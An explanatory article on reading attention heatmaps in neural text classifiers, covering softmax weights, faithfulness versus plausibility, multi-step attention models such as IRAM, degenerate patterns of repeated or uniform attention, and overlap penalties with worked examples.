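# Attention heatmaps in text classifiers: what they show about a model's use of its capacity

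## What are attention weights, and how is a heatmap of them read?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Many neural network classifiers contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word position in the text a non-negative number called an attention weight. The weights over one text sum to 1. The classifier uses them to compute a weighted average of its internal representations of the words, and predicts the class from that average. An attention heatmap displays the text with each word shaded according to its weight. Researchers have used these heatmaps since the mid-2010s to explain single predictions and to judge whether a model uses all of its parts.

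Attention entered language processing through machine translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced it in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* because earlier neural systems compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and translated long sentences poorly as a result. Designers of text classifiers soon adopted it. Most of the founding experiments on attention in classifiers date from 2017 to 2022 and used recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, have since replaced recurrent networks in most applications. Researchers still use recurrent classifiers to study attention because the basic version has only one set of weights per text. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based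 Explanation*, chose a recurrent classifier after preliminary trials with transformers suggested they were unlikely to find a single layer or attention unit whose weights would convince a human reader.

### From words to a prediction

Given the invented five-word review "the film is not dull", the classifier first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in large text collections. Tutek and Šnajder (2018) used ready-made GloVe vectors of 300 numbers each in *Iterative Recursive Attention Model for Interpretable Sequence Classification*. At this stage, "dull" has the same vector in every sentence.

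An encoder then adds the context. The usual choice was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries a memory vector, the cell state c, from word to word. At word t it performs two updates:

cₜ = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ∘ tanh(cₜ)

The vector gₜ holds new content computed from the current word vector and the previous output hₜ₋₁. The vectors fₜ, iₜ and oₜ are gates with entries between 0 and 1, and ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate fₜ controls how much of the old memory is kept, iₜ how much new content is added, and oₜ how much of the memory goes into the output hₜ. A bidirectional LSTM consists of two such networks, one running from the first word to the last and the other backwards. Joining their outputs at each position gives the hidden state, the encoder's vector for that word.

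Each of the five words now has a hidden state. Each hidden state holds information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the text around its word, as Bahdanau and colleagues wrote of their own encoder. The hidden state at "dull" differs from the one it would have in "the film is very dull" because the forward network has already processed "not" by the time it reaches that word.

The classifier weights the hidden states by comparing each one with another vector, the query q. In translation, the query comes from the network that produces the output, so it changes with every output word. A classifier produces no output text, so designers have taken the query from other sources. Nguyen and colleagues join the last forward and last backward states into one vector for the whole text. Tutek and Šnajder start from the final cell state. The classifiers in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019)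 use a learned context vector, which is the same for every text once training has ended.

The comparison yields one number per word, the score eₜ. The additive form of the scoring function goes back to Bahdanau and colleagues:

eₜ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂q)

Here W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and v is a learned vector. The formula describes a small neural network: it transforms the hidden state and the query, adds them, squashes every entry into the range from −1 to 1, and combines the entries into a single score. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried functions that multiply the two vectors instead:

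eₜ = qᵀhₜ (dot product)

eₜ = qᵀWhₜ (bilinear)

For vectors of a given length, the dot product is largest when they point in the same direction. It requires the query and hidden state to have the same number of entries and lie in the same space. The bilinear form removes this restriction with a learned matrix W. Transformers divide the dot product by √m, where m is the length of the vectors, so that scores do not grow with vector size. A 2017 tutorial, *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, rates the additive form as more flexible than the dot product and says it usually needs fewer parameters than the bilinear form. The choice seems to matter little for what heatmaps reveal. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reports broadly comparable results for additive and scaled dot-product scores.

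The softmax function turns the scores into weights. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

With invented scores for the review, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Word | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.031 |
| film | 1 | 2.72 | 0.084 |
| is | 0 | 1.00 | 0.031 |
| not | 2 | 7.39 | 0.230 |
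| dull | 3 | 20.09 | 0.624 |
| Total | | 32.19 | 1.000 |

One extra point of score multiplies a word's weight by about 2.7 relative to the other words' weights, so modest differences in score become large differences in weight. No weight is exactly zero.

The summary is the weighted sum of the hidden states, s = Σ αₜhₜ. An output layer multiplies it by a learned vector θ and converts the result into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(θ·s). Because the summary is a sum, each position contributes its weight times θ·hₜ, the evidence for the positive class in its hidden state. Suppose this evidence is 2.0 at "dull", 1.5 at "not", 0.1 at "the", 0.3 at "film" and 0.2 at "is". The contributions are then 1.248 from "dull", 0.345 from "not" and 0.034 from the other three together. They add up to 1.63, and the sigmoid gives a probability of 0.84 that the review is positive.

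Training adjusts all of these components together, on texts with known classes, until the predictions come close to the labels. In ordinary training, the labels give only each text's class and nobody marks which words deserve weight, so the attention weights take whatever values help lower the prediction error. Jain and Wallace, the reply to them, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), and Tutek and Šnajder's *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) all used this design, with small variations, as their standard test model.

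### From weights to a picture

An attention map is the table of attention weights for one input, and a heatmap shows that table as shaded cells, with darker cells for larger weights. For the five-word review, the map has a single row. The cell for "dull" is the darkest, the cell for "not" is clearly lighter, and the other three are almost blank.

The shading convention varies. In the first attention heatmaps, which Bahdanau and colleagues printed for four sentences, black stands for 0 and white for 1. The English source words run across the top and the French output words run down the side, so each row shows the weights used to produce one French word. Most of the bright cells lie along the diagonal because the two languages mostly keep the same word order. Where the order differs, the bright cells move off the diagonal. In the French for "European Economic Area", for example, the row for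 "zone" has its weight on "Area", two words further on. The row for "l'" in "l'homme" has weight on both "the" and "man", which fits French grammar, since the article depends on the noun that follows. Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that such rows show which source positions counted as more important for each output word. A reader can check a translation heatmap against a dictionary, but has no comparable reference for a heatmap of a film review.

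Classifiers have maps with several rows when they compute attention more than once. Steps are attention operations in sequence, where later ones can use the results of earlier ones. Hops are several attention distributions computed in parallel over the same hidden states, and heads are the parallel attention units in a layer of a transformer. In the usual layout the words run across and the steps or hops run down. Every row sums to 1. The map can need extra columns if the steps build on one another. Tutek and Šnajder's 2018 classifier adds each step's summary to the list of hidden states, where later steps can give it weight, and passes only the last summary to the output. An invented map for three such steps could look like this:

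| | the | film | is | not | dull | summary 1 | summary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.031 | 0.084 | 0.031 | 0.230 | 0.624 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.500 |

The weights on the right of the first two rows are always zero because those summaries do not exist yet. Each row shows how one step spread its weight. Step 2, for example, put most of it on "not" and a fifth on the result of step 1. Each column shows whether different steps favoured the same word. In the last row, most of the weight is on the two earlier summaries, so the words affect the output mainly through them. The small weights on "not" and "dull" in that row therefore understate how much those words contribute. A heatmap of hops does not need summary columns.

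Shades also depend on the length of the text, which differs greatly between the two datasets that most of these experiments use. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains 11,855 single sentences, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) drew from 10,662 snippets of film reviews for *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. Three people judged the sentiment of each of the 215,154 phrases in these sentences, and the judgments fall into five classes from very negative to very positive. Many experiments drop the neutral class and merge the rest into positive and negative.

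The other dataset, Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, is usually called IMDb after the film website. It contains whole reviews, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, all strongly positive or strongly negative. In the versions that Jain and Wallace prepared, an SST text has 19 words on average and an IMDb text 179. If a classifier spread its attention evenly, each word would get about 0.053 in an SST text of average length and 0.006 in an IMDb one. A weight of 0.05 is therefore unremarkable in a typical SST sentence but about nine times the average in a typical IMDb review. Nguyen and colleagues deal with this by rescaling each map so that its smallest weight becomes 0 and its largest 1. However, this can give a nearly flat map the same contrast as a sharply peaked one.

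### From a dark cell to an important word

Readers of a heatmap usually go further and take the darkest words as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace print a map of a scathing film review in which the word "waste" stands out, while the classifier puts the probability of a positive review at 0.01. They write that it is tempting to conclude that "waste" was largely responsible. This habit was already widespread. They quote Li and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and in 2018 Tutek and Šnajder called it a "good retrospective explanation" of a classifier's decision. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice back to work from 2015, soon after the attention mechanism appeared.

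By 2020, Tutek and Šnajder were describing this reading as an assumption that the weight at a position faithfully measures the importance of the input word there. The classifier's design doesn't guarantee this, because the weight multiplies a hidden state that also includes information from other words. In the five-word review, "dull" has the darkest cell, yet the prediction is positive. If the cell reflected the word alone, the classifier would have to be counting "dull" as praise. It is more likely that the hidden state at "dull" already represents "not dull", but the heatmap doesn't confirm this. The output also depends on what the hidden state contains, so a state with a large weight contributes little if it holds hardly any evidence for either class.

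Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input mattered more to the model. They note that people who use heatmaps this way commonly assume that each part contributes independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse. Negation is an obvious counterexample, because a word like "not" can change how other words contribute.

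Jacovi and Goldberg's paper also established the terms for judging such claims. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it looks right to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon do better with this system's help because they would trust the sensible-looking heatmaps, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out human judgment as a test of faithfulness. The two properties are easily confused. For example, Tutek and Šnajder's 2020 definition of a faithful set of weights relies on words that a human reader would consider relevant, which is a matter of plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard.

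Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, compare attention maps with the words that annotators marked as their reasons for choosing a class. Faithfulness can't be checked this way, because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning in human terms. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that uses the same two concepts, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model. Since Jain and Wallace's paper, researchers have disputed whether attention weights in recurrent classifiers pass such tests.

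Readers may also draw conclusions about the architecture from a heatmap with several rows. Capacity here means the extra steps, hops or heads that an architecture offers, and a classifier uses them if removing them changes what it can predict. Testing this requires an experiment that removes them and compares the predictions, and three nearly identical rows in a heatmap are a reason to run one.

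## What did heatmaps show in classifiers that attend several times?

Designers added further attention steps because a single weighted average handles some sentences badly, such as the review "the film is not dull". With a linear output layer, the summary's evidence for the positive class is a weighted average of the evidence at each position, so it can't fall outside the range of those values. Suppose each hidden state represented only its own word, with evidence of −0.5 at "not", −2.0 at "dull" and 0 elsewhere. No set of weights could then bring the average above 0, so the classifier could never recognise the review as positive. To reverse the evidence from "dull", the model has to combine it with "not", either in the encoder, before attention starts, or in a later computation.

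In *Aspect Level Sentiment Classification with Deep Memory Network*, Tang, Qin and Liu (2016) stacked attention steps because, they wrote, a weighted average is not powerful enough for negation, intensification and contrast. Their model classifies the opinion about one aspect of a product or restaurant, such as the food or the service. It has no recurrent encoder and applies attention directly to word vectors, so only the attention steps combine information from different words. The steps share parameters, so the nine-step version is no larger than the one-step version. Accuracy on restaurant reviews rose from 76.1% with one step to 78.6% with two and 81.0% with nine. On laptop reviews it rose from 67.7% with one step to 71.1% with two and peaked at 72.4% with seven. Negation still caused errors, for example in a review calling dinner "never disappointing", and Tang and colleagues blamed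 the averaging inside each step.

Sentences such as "good but far too long" are also difficult, because their two halves express opposite opinions. The clause after "but" generally dominates, according to *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016), which built this rule into a classifier's training. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020) counts 210 such sentences among the 1,821 in the two-class SST test set, or about 12%. A single attention step can handle them by putting its weight on the second clause, but its heatmap then leaves out the first. Tutek and Šnajder objected in 2018 that ordinary attention points only to the part of the sentence that agrees with the final decision. They wanted a sequence of steps in which a reader could see the model weigh the two sides.

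A better encoder can remove some of the need for extra attention steps. In *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) averaged results over many training runs and found that building in the "but" rule did not help. Word vectors from ELMo, a pretrained network whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, gave significantly better results. Their analysis suggested that ELMo had learned the rule implicitly, so one attention step over such vectors may be enough.

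### The iterative recursive attention model

Tutek and Šnajder adapted their 2018 classifier, the iterative recursive attention model (IRAM), from a system that answers fill-in-the-blank questions about news articles and children's books. *Iterative Alternating Neural Attention for Machine Reading* (Sordoni, Bachman and colleagues, 2016) presented that earlier system. At each of its eight steps, it attends to the question, then uses the result to attend to the document. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, takes in both results and keeps a running state that guides the next step. The probability of an answer is the total weight that the last step puts on that answer's occurrences in the document.

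Sentiment classification involves no question, so IRAM works with only one text and a query that changes from step to step. In the formulas below, k is the step number and t is the position.

1. The encoder, a bidirectional LSTM, produces the hidden states h₁ to h_N for the N words. Its final cell state becomes the initial query q₁. A larger version of the model adds another LSTM layer and a further layer to prepare this query.

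2. Bilinear attention with the query qₖ gives each position a weight αₖₜ, and the weighted sum is a raw summary:

   rₖ = Σₜ αₖₜhₜ

3. A highway layer transforms the raw summary into the final one, sₖ = F(rₖ). This layer computes a nonlinear function f of its input and a gate g with entries between 0 and 1, and mixes the new version with the old:

   F(r) = g ∘ f(r) + (1 − g) ∘ r

4. IRAM appends sₖ to the list of hidden states.

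5. The GRU updates the query. Its input is the summary sₖ and its previous state is the query qₖ. From these it computes a candidate q̃ₖ and an update gate u:

   qₖ₊₁ = (1 − u) ∘ qₖ + u ∘ q̃ₖ

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the chosen number of attention steps is complete, and components of the same type share their parameters across the repetitions. Only the last summary then goes to the classifier, a maxout network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its input.

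Without the highway layer's nonlinear function, an appended summary would be a weighted average of hidden states already in the list, and Tutek and Šnajder point out that it would add no new information. They withheld the earlier summaries from the classifier so that the network would have to pass information from step to step. This also means that an early summary can differ in sentiment from the final prediction.

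An early step can therefore affect the prediction in two ways. Its summary can receive weight at a later step, which carries its content forward, and it can change the query, which affects the words the next step selects. For "the film is not dull", the first step would ideally summarise "dull" and the second would combine that summary with "not". The highway layer would then reverse the sentiment. A single step that gave weight to both words might also allow the model to reverse the sentiment, because the highway layer and the maxout network are nonlinear. Tutek and Šnajder argue that extra steps make the combination easier to learn and interpret.

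### Three rows on the same word

IRAM did not behave as intended when trained on SST with three steps. In Tutek and Šnajder's heatmap, all three rows have their weight on the same element of the sentence, and the columns for the two earlier summaries show a weight of 0. They concluded that the attention mechanism "fails to use its capacity", so they added an overlap penalty to the training loss.

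The algebra supports them for this map. Write β₁ and β₂ for the weights that step 3 puts on the two earlier summaries. The last summary is

s₃ = F(Σₜ α₃ₜhₜ + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂)

With β₁ = β₂ = 0, this becomes

s₃ = F(Σₜ α₃ₜhₜ)

The first row of the map equals the third, so α₁ₜ = α₃ₜ for every word, and s₃ = s₁. A single attention step with the same weights, hidden states and highway layer therefore gives exactly the same vector. Passing the first summary to the classifier and skipping the other two steps would leave the prediction unchanged.

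Softmax weights are never exactly 0, so the equality is approximate. Let ε be the total weight on the earlier summaries, s̄ their weighted average and m the weighted average of the words, each computed with weights rescaled to sum to 1. The input to the highway layer is then (1 − ε)m + εs̄, which differs from m by ε(s̄ − m). With ε = 0.001, the earlier summaries move the input a thousandth of the way from m to s̄.

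Tutek and Šnajder also inferred from the empty columns that the model does not refine its query. The empty columns alone can't establish this, because the GRU updates the query whether or not a later step gives weight to the summaries. If the first two steps had attended to other words, they could still have guided the third. The identical rows are better evidence, since they show that any change in the query had no visible effect on the weights. But a query can change substantially without a visible effect on the heatmap. In a 19-word sentence, a word that scores 10 points above each of the others has a weight of 0.999, and a new query that cuts its lead to 8 points only lowers the weight to 0.994.

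One printed map can't show how common the pattern is. In the doctoral thesis *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling*, Tutek (2022) says that IRAM without the penalty "often" attends to the same inputs at each step, but gives no frequency.

The consequence of repeated rows depends on the architecture. Tang and colleagues printed the weights from five steps for the sentence "great food but the service was dreadful!", using two versions of their classifier. One version computes weights from word meaning alone, and the other also uses each word's distance from the aspect. The weight on "dreadful" at each step was as follows.

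| Version and aspect | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning only, "service" | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.40 | Correct |
| Meaning only, "food" | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.43 | Wrong |
| With distance, "service" | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | Correct |
| With distance, "food" | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.19 | Correct |

The version with distances has almost the same weights at every step, and both its predictions are right. The other version's weights change considerably between steps. For "food", they move towards "dreadful", which describes the service, and the prediction is wrong. More steps still improved the accuracy of both versions on the restaurant reviews.

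This is possible because each of Tang and colleagues' steps also transforms its input. If x is the vector entering a step, v the weighted sum of word vectors and B a learned matrix, the step outputs v + Bx. Starting from the aspect vector a, one step produces v + Ba, and two steps with identical attention weights produce v + Bv + B²a. The second step therefore changes the result even when its row in the heatmap is the same as the first. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from repeating the transformation rather than from rereading the words. *MHLAT* (2023), a later classifier for medical codes, differs even more from IRAM in this respect. It attends twice, by analogy with people who reread a passage, and recomputes the hidden states in between, so the two summaries would differ even if the weights were equal.

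### Thirty hops on one tweet

The same redundancy appeared a year before IRAM in a model that computes its attention distributions in parallel. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-Attentive Sentence Embedding*, argued that one weighted sum usually captures one component of a sentence, while a sentence can have several, for instance two clauses joined by "and". They gave their classifier r hops, each with its own distribution over the hidden states of a bidirectional LSTM:

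A = softmax(W₂ tanh(W₁Hᵀ))

M = AH

Each row of H is one hidden state. All hops share the learned matrix W₁, but each has its own learned row in W₂. The softmax applies to each row separately, and its output A is the attention map. Each row of M is the summary from one hop, and a fully connected layer takes all the summaries as input. The hops can differ only if their rows in W₂ differ after training.

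Lin and colleagues trained a version with 30 hops to predict which of five age ranges a tweet's author belonged to. They picked one test tweet at random and plotted 6 of the 30 hops from a model without an overlap penalty, and said these six reflected all 30. The rows were largely redundant. When they added up all 30 rows, much of the weight was on the word "it", which they considered not very relevant to the author's age.

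Identical hops collapse in much the same way as identical steps in IRAM. If every row of A is the same, every row of M is the same summary m. Let Uⱼ be the part of the fully connected layer that receives the summary from hop j. The layer then computes

U₁m + U₂m + … + U₃₀m = (U₁ + U₂ + … + U₃₀)m

One hop with the summed matrix would give the same output with fewer parameters. In the largest version of Lin and colleagues' age classifier, this layer has 72 million of the model's 73.2 million parameters, but would need only 2.4 million with a single hop.

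Thirty hops may have been more than the task required. Lin and colleagues varied the number of hops from 1 to 30 in models with a penalty, for the tweets and for a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Several hops did significantly better than one, but any number between 10 and 30 gave similar results.

### Four kinds of degenerate attention

The maps from these models, together with two other cases, suggest four patterns in which extra attention may add nothing. The patterns can occur together, as in Lin and colleagues' heatmap of a tweet, where some rows are both repeated and parked.

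| Pattern | What the heatmap displays | What the extra steps or hops may amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | All rows are nearly the same | Copies of one summary |
| Uniform | Every position has the same shade | A plain average of the hidden states |
| Pass-through | Nearly all weight is on the previous summary | A forwarded copy of an earlier result |
| Parked | The weight is on a word with no bearing on the class | Nearly the same vector for every text |

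Uniform attention makes the weights unnecessary, because an ordinary average gives the same summary. When Sordoni and colleagues forced the weights over the question to be uniform and left the weights over the document free, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 64.3% when the missing word in a children's book was a common noun, and from 68.6% to 66.0% when it was a name. They also expected some searches to end in nearly uniform weights, for instance when the document lacked the information needed at that step, and they added a gate that can exclude the results of such a step.

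Uniform weights can also result from how a model is initialized. In 2020, Tutek and Šnajder tested recurrent classifiers by changing the attention weights after training. The changes affected performance with additive attention but not with scaled dot-product attention, because the dot-product weights had become uniform in every run and shuffling equal weights has no effect. The only remedy they found, after exhaustive experiments, was to draw the query's initial values from a different distribution.

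PyTorch, the software library they used, draws the starting values of this learned query from a narrow range by default. For hidden states with 300 entries, the values fall between −0.058 and 0.058, with a standard deviation of 0.033. When Tutek and Šnajder instead drew them from a standard normal distribution, which has a standard deviation of 1, the weights no longer became uniform.

The scale matters because it affects how much the attention weights differ at the start of training. After the division by √300, the scores of two words typically differ by the standard deviation of the query values times the typical difference between entries of the two hidden states. If the entries typically differ by 0.3, the scores differ by about 0.01 and the weights by 1% under the default, compared with about 0.3 and 35% under the standard normal distribution.

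Tutek and Šnajder suspect that the small starting values made the weights too similar to tell apart from uniform ones. This doesn't fully explain why training failed to pull the weights apart later. The effect of a word's score on the evidence in the summary is

∂(θ·s)/∂eₜ = αₜ(θ·hₜ − θ·s)

This formula does not depend directly on the size of the query. Training can raise or lower a score as long as the evidence at that word differs from the average. However, an encoder trained under nearly uniform weights may learn to spread similar evidence over all positions, which would shrink the difference towards 0. This is a conjecture, but the experiment does show that a uniform map can result from a default setting rather than from anything about the texts.

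Pass-through requires an architecture like IRAM, where later steps can attend to earlier summaries. Tutek and Šnajder recognised that the first step could attend to any words and every later step could then give all its weight to the summary before it. The rows of such a heatmap look different, so a reader who checks only for repetition will miss the problem, and an overlap penalty can miss it too. The later steps add no new words, but they may still transform the summary, because each step applies the highway layer again (s₂ = F(s₁)). Tutek reports that IRAM trained with the penalty uses pass-through only for straightforward inputs without contrasting parts.

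Parked attention is the hardest of the four to recognise in a heatmap, because the hidden state under the dark cell can also hold information about the rest of the text. If the state at "it" held only that word, the vector would be nearly the same in every tweet, and the hop would act as a constant. The age classifier depended on more than a constant. Lin and colleagues measured its accuracy at 79.3% even without the penalty, compared with 77.4% for a bidirectional LSTM that replaced attention with the largest value of each entry across the hidden states.

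### When one step is enough

Rows may also repeat because a sentence is simple enough to need only one attention step. Tutek and Šnajder describe SST as relatively simple, with at most two contrasting aspects per sentence. A second step adds little when a sentence is positive throughout. Even when a sentence contains "but" or "not", the encoder may have combined its parts before the first attention step.

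Sordoni and colleagues saw something similar in question answering. Their model's attention to a question about the decline of the Italian language moved over eight steps from the blank to "schools" and then settled on "needs". While it stayed there, attention to the article became increasingly concentrated on the correct answer, "Italian". The model was therefore still making progress while the heatmap's rows over the question repeated. Across their examples, attention to the question mostly stayed at or near the blank, and they concluded that the words next to the blank were enough to answer most questions. They suggested that hard examples would benefit from more steps and easy ones from fewer.

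This suggestion fits a comparison by Sordoni and colleagues, who tested their eight-step system and a Stanford reader that attends only once on 100 news articles. Each system correctly answered 13 questions where the article closely matched the wording around the blank and 39 where it paraphrased that wording. Of the 17 questions classed as ambiguous or hard, the eight-step system answered five correctly and the Stanford reader one. A difference of four questions is weak evidence, and the systems also differed in their word vectors and training. Still, if extra steps help only on a few hard cases, they would appear unused in most heatmaps.

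Extra steps can also fail to improve results on an entire task. The thesis *Concept-Based Embeddings for Natural Language Processing* (2018) tested repeated attention on two datasets of opinions about specific aspects and found no improvement. On the smaller dataset, performance fell significantly, which the thesis attributes to the additional parameters. Tang and colleagues had reported steady gains on a similar task with a model whose steps share parameters.

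If the rows are alike because the sentences need only one step, they should differ for sentences that need more. Comparing maps of simple sentences with maps of sentences containing "but" or a negation would test this, although identical rows in the second group could also mean that the encoder had already handled the contrast or negation. IRAM allows a more direct check because its classifier takes a single summary. An experimenter can give the classifier s₁ instead of s₃ for every test sentence and count how many predictions change. If few change even for sentences with "but" or a negation, the trained classifier is making little use of its later steps. The hope behind the penalties was that using these steps would improve predictions, which this check does not test.

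## How can repeated attention be measured and penalised?

A heatmap displays only one text, so to measure how often a classifier repeats its attention, researchers need a score they can compute for every text in a dataset. They usually compare pairs of rows in an attention map, then average the results over the pairs and over many texts. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) compared attention heads in this way, averaging over the sentences or words of a corpus. *MHSAN* (2020), a study of matching images with text, reports the average overlap between attention maps on a test set of 5,000 items for one model trained with an overlap penalty and one trained without it.

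An overlap penalty is a measure of overlap multiplied by a coefficient and added to the classification loss. Training then reduces the measured overlap along with the prediction errors. Tutek and Šnajder added such a penalty to IRAM after they saw identical rows in its heatmap. A penalty's effect depends on which measure it uses, because some stay low even when attention repeats across steps.

### Five measures on four maps

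Four invented maps of "the film is not dull" show the differences. Each has three steps, five words and two columns for earlier summaries.

| Map | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One word | 1 on "dull" | 1 on "dull" | 1 on "dull" |
| (b) Uniform | 0.2 on every word | 0.2 on every word | 0.2 on every word |
| (c) Pass-through | 1 on "dull" | 1 on summary 1 | 1 on summary 2 |
| (d) Different words | 1 on "dull" | 1 on "not" | 1 on "film" |

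Write aᵢ for row i of the map and aᵢₜ for its weight at position t. The dot product multiplies the two weights at each position and adds up the results:

aᵢ·aⱼ = Σₜ aᵢₜaⱼₜ

The dot product of two attention rows is 1 if both put all their weight on the same position and 0 if no position has weight in both. For two identical rows, it equals the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks as the weight spreads out. Two uniform rows over N positions, for example, have a dot product of 1/N.

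Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(aᵢ, aⱼ) = aᵢ·aⱼ / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖aⱼ‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Identical rows have a cosine of 1, whether their weight is concentrated on a few tokens or spread evenly.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each row with m, the average of the two rows:

JS(aᵢ, aⱼ) = ½ KL(aᵢ‖m) + ½ KL(aⱼ‖m)

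KL(p‖q) = Σₜ pₜ log(pₜ/qₜ)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the distribution q differs from p. With logarithms to base 2, JS is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that give weight to none of the same positions. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) used JS to compare the heads of BERT, a pretrained transformer, and found that heads in the same layer often had similar distributions.

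Entropy describes a single row:

H(a) = −Σₜ aₜ log aₜ

The entropy of the attention weights is 0 if one position has all the weight and log N if N positions share it equally. The fifth measure, which applies only to models like IRAM, is the total weight on earlier summaries, averaged over the steps that have any to attend to.

| Measure | (a) One word | (b) Uniform | (c) Pass-through | (d) Different words |
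|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean dot product | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean cosine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean JS divergence (bits) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean entropy (bits) | 0 | 2.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight on earlier summaries | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Cosine and JS divergence both detect the repetition in (a) and (b), and entropy distinguishes those two maps. Only the weight on earlier summaries distinguishes (c) from (d). *Similarity Analysis* also used the Pearson correlation, which would be a poor choice for these maps because it is undefined for (b), where the uniform rows have no variance.

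Map (d) may be ideal for Lin and colleagues' hops, because their classifier takes every hop's summary as input. But IRAM's classifier receives only the last summary, and step 3 of map (d) gives no weight to summaries 1 and 2, so the first two steps can influence the prediction only through the query. A more useful IRAM map would split the weight in steps 2 and 3 between a new word and the previous step's summary. The dot products would be 0 in that map too, so low overlap cannot distinguish it from (c) or (d).

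Averages over pairs and texts can also hide repetition. A mean cosine of 0.2 could come from slight overlap in every text, or from complete repetition in a fifth of the texts and none in the rest. Two identical heads among 16 form only one of 120 pairs, so they barely move the mean. *Similarity Analysis* avoids this by recording each head's similarity to the closest head in the other layer or model. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) compared heads in successive layers of BERT by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two rows. It found a similarity of around 0.8 for the most similar head, while some heads computed distributions unlike those in earlier layers.

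### The IRAM penalty

Tutek and Šnajder based their penalty on the dot product:

L = γ/(2T) · Σ_{i≠j} [AAᵀ]ᵢⱼ

T is the number of steps, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The attention map A has one row per step and N + T − 1 columns, one for each of the N words and the first T − 1 summaries. The last summary has no column because no step can attend to it. Multiplying A by its transpose gives a T × T table in which entry (i, j) is the dot product aᵢ·aⱼ. The sum leaves out the diagonal because it holds each row's dot product with itself. Each pair of different rows appears twice, so the sum is multiplied by ½.

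In map (a), all six off-diagonal entries are 1, so the sum is 6 and the penalty is 6γ/(2 × 3) = γ. In map (b), each entry is 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the penalty is 0.2γ. The penalty is 0 for maps (c) and (d).

The value for (b) depends on the length of the text. Tutek and Šnajder cut IMDb reviews off at 200 words, and three uniform rows over 200 words give a penalty of only 0.005γ. The first section's invented map for "the film is not dull", which has three clearly different rows, gives 0.112γ. The penalty is therefore higher for that varied map than for complete repetition spread over a long review.

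The number of steps matters too. Tutek and Šnajder divided by T to adjust for the number of comparisons, but T steps form T(T − 1)/2 pairs. If all steps put their full weight on one word, the penalty is

γ/(2T) · T(T − 1) = γ(T − 1)/2

This is 0.5γ for two steps, γ for three and 2γ for five. The same γ therefore gives a stronger penalty in a model with more steps, which makes it harder to compare models with different numbers of steps. Dividing by the number of pairs would remove this dependence.

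A penalty influences training through its slope, and the slope reveals two more weaknesses. If eᵢₜ is the score of position t in step i, and row j stays fixed, then

∂(aᵢ·aⱼ)/∂eᵢₜ = aᵢₜ(aⱼₜ − aᵢ·aⱼ)

Training lowers the scores of positions where this slope is positive and raises the others. For two uniform rows over the words, both terms in the bracket equal 1/N, so the slope is 0 at every word. The penalty for map (b) is therefore not only small but also gives training no direction in which to separate the words. The slope is also close to 0 when the repetition is sharp. If two rows over a 19-word sentence both put 0.999 of their weight on one word, the slope at that word is about 0.001. If they both put 0.5 on that word and spread the rest evenly, it is about 0.12. The penalty therefore separates steps more easily before their weights become extreme.

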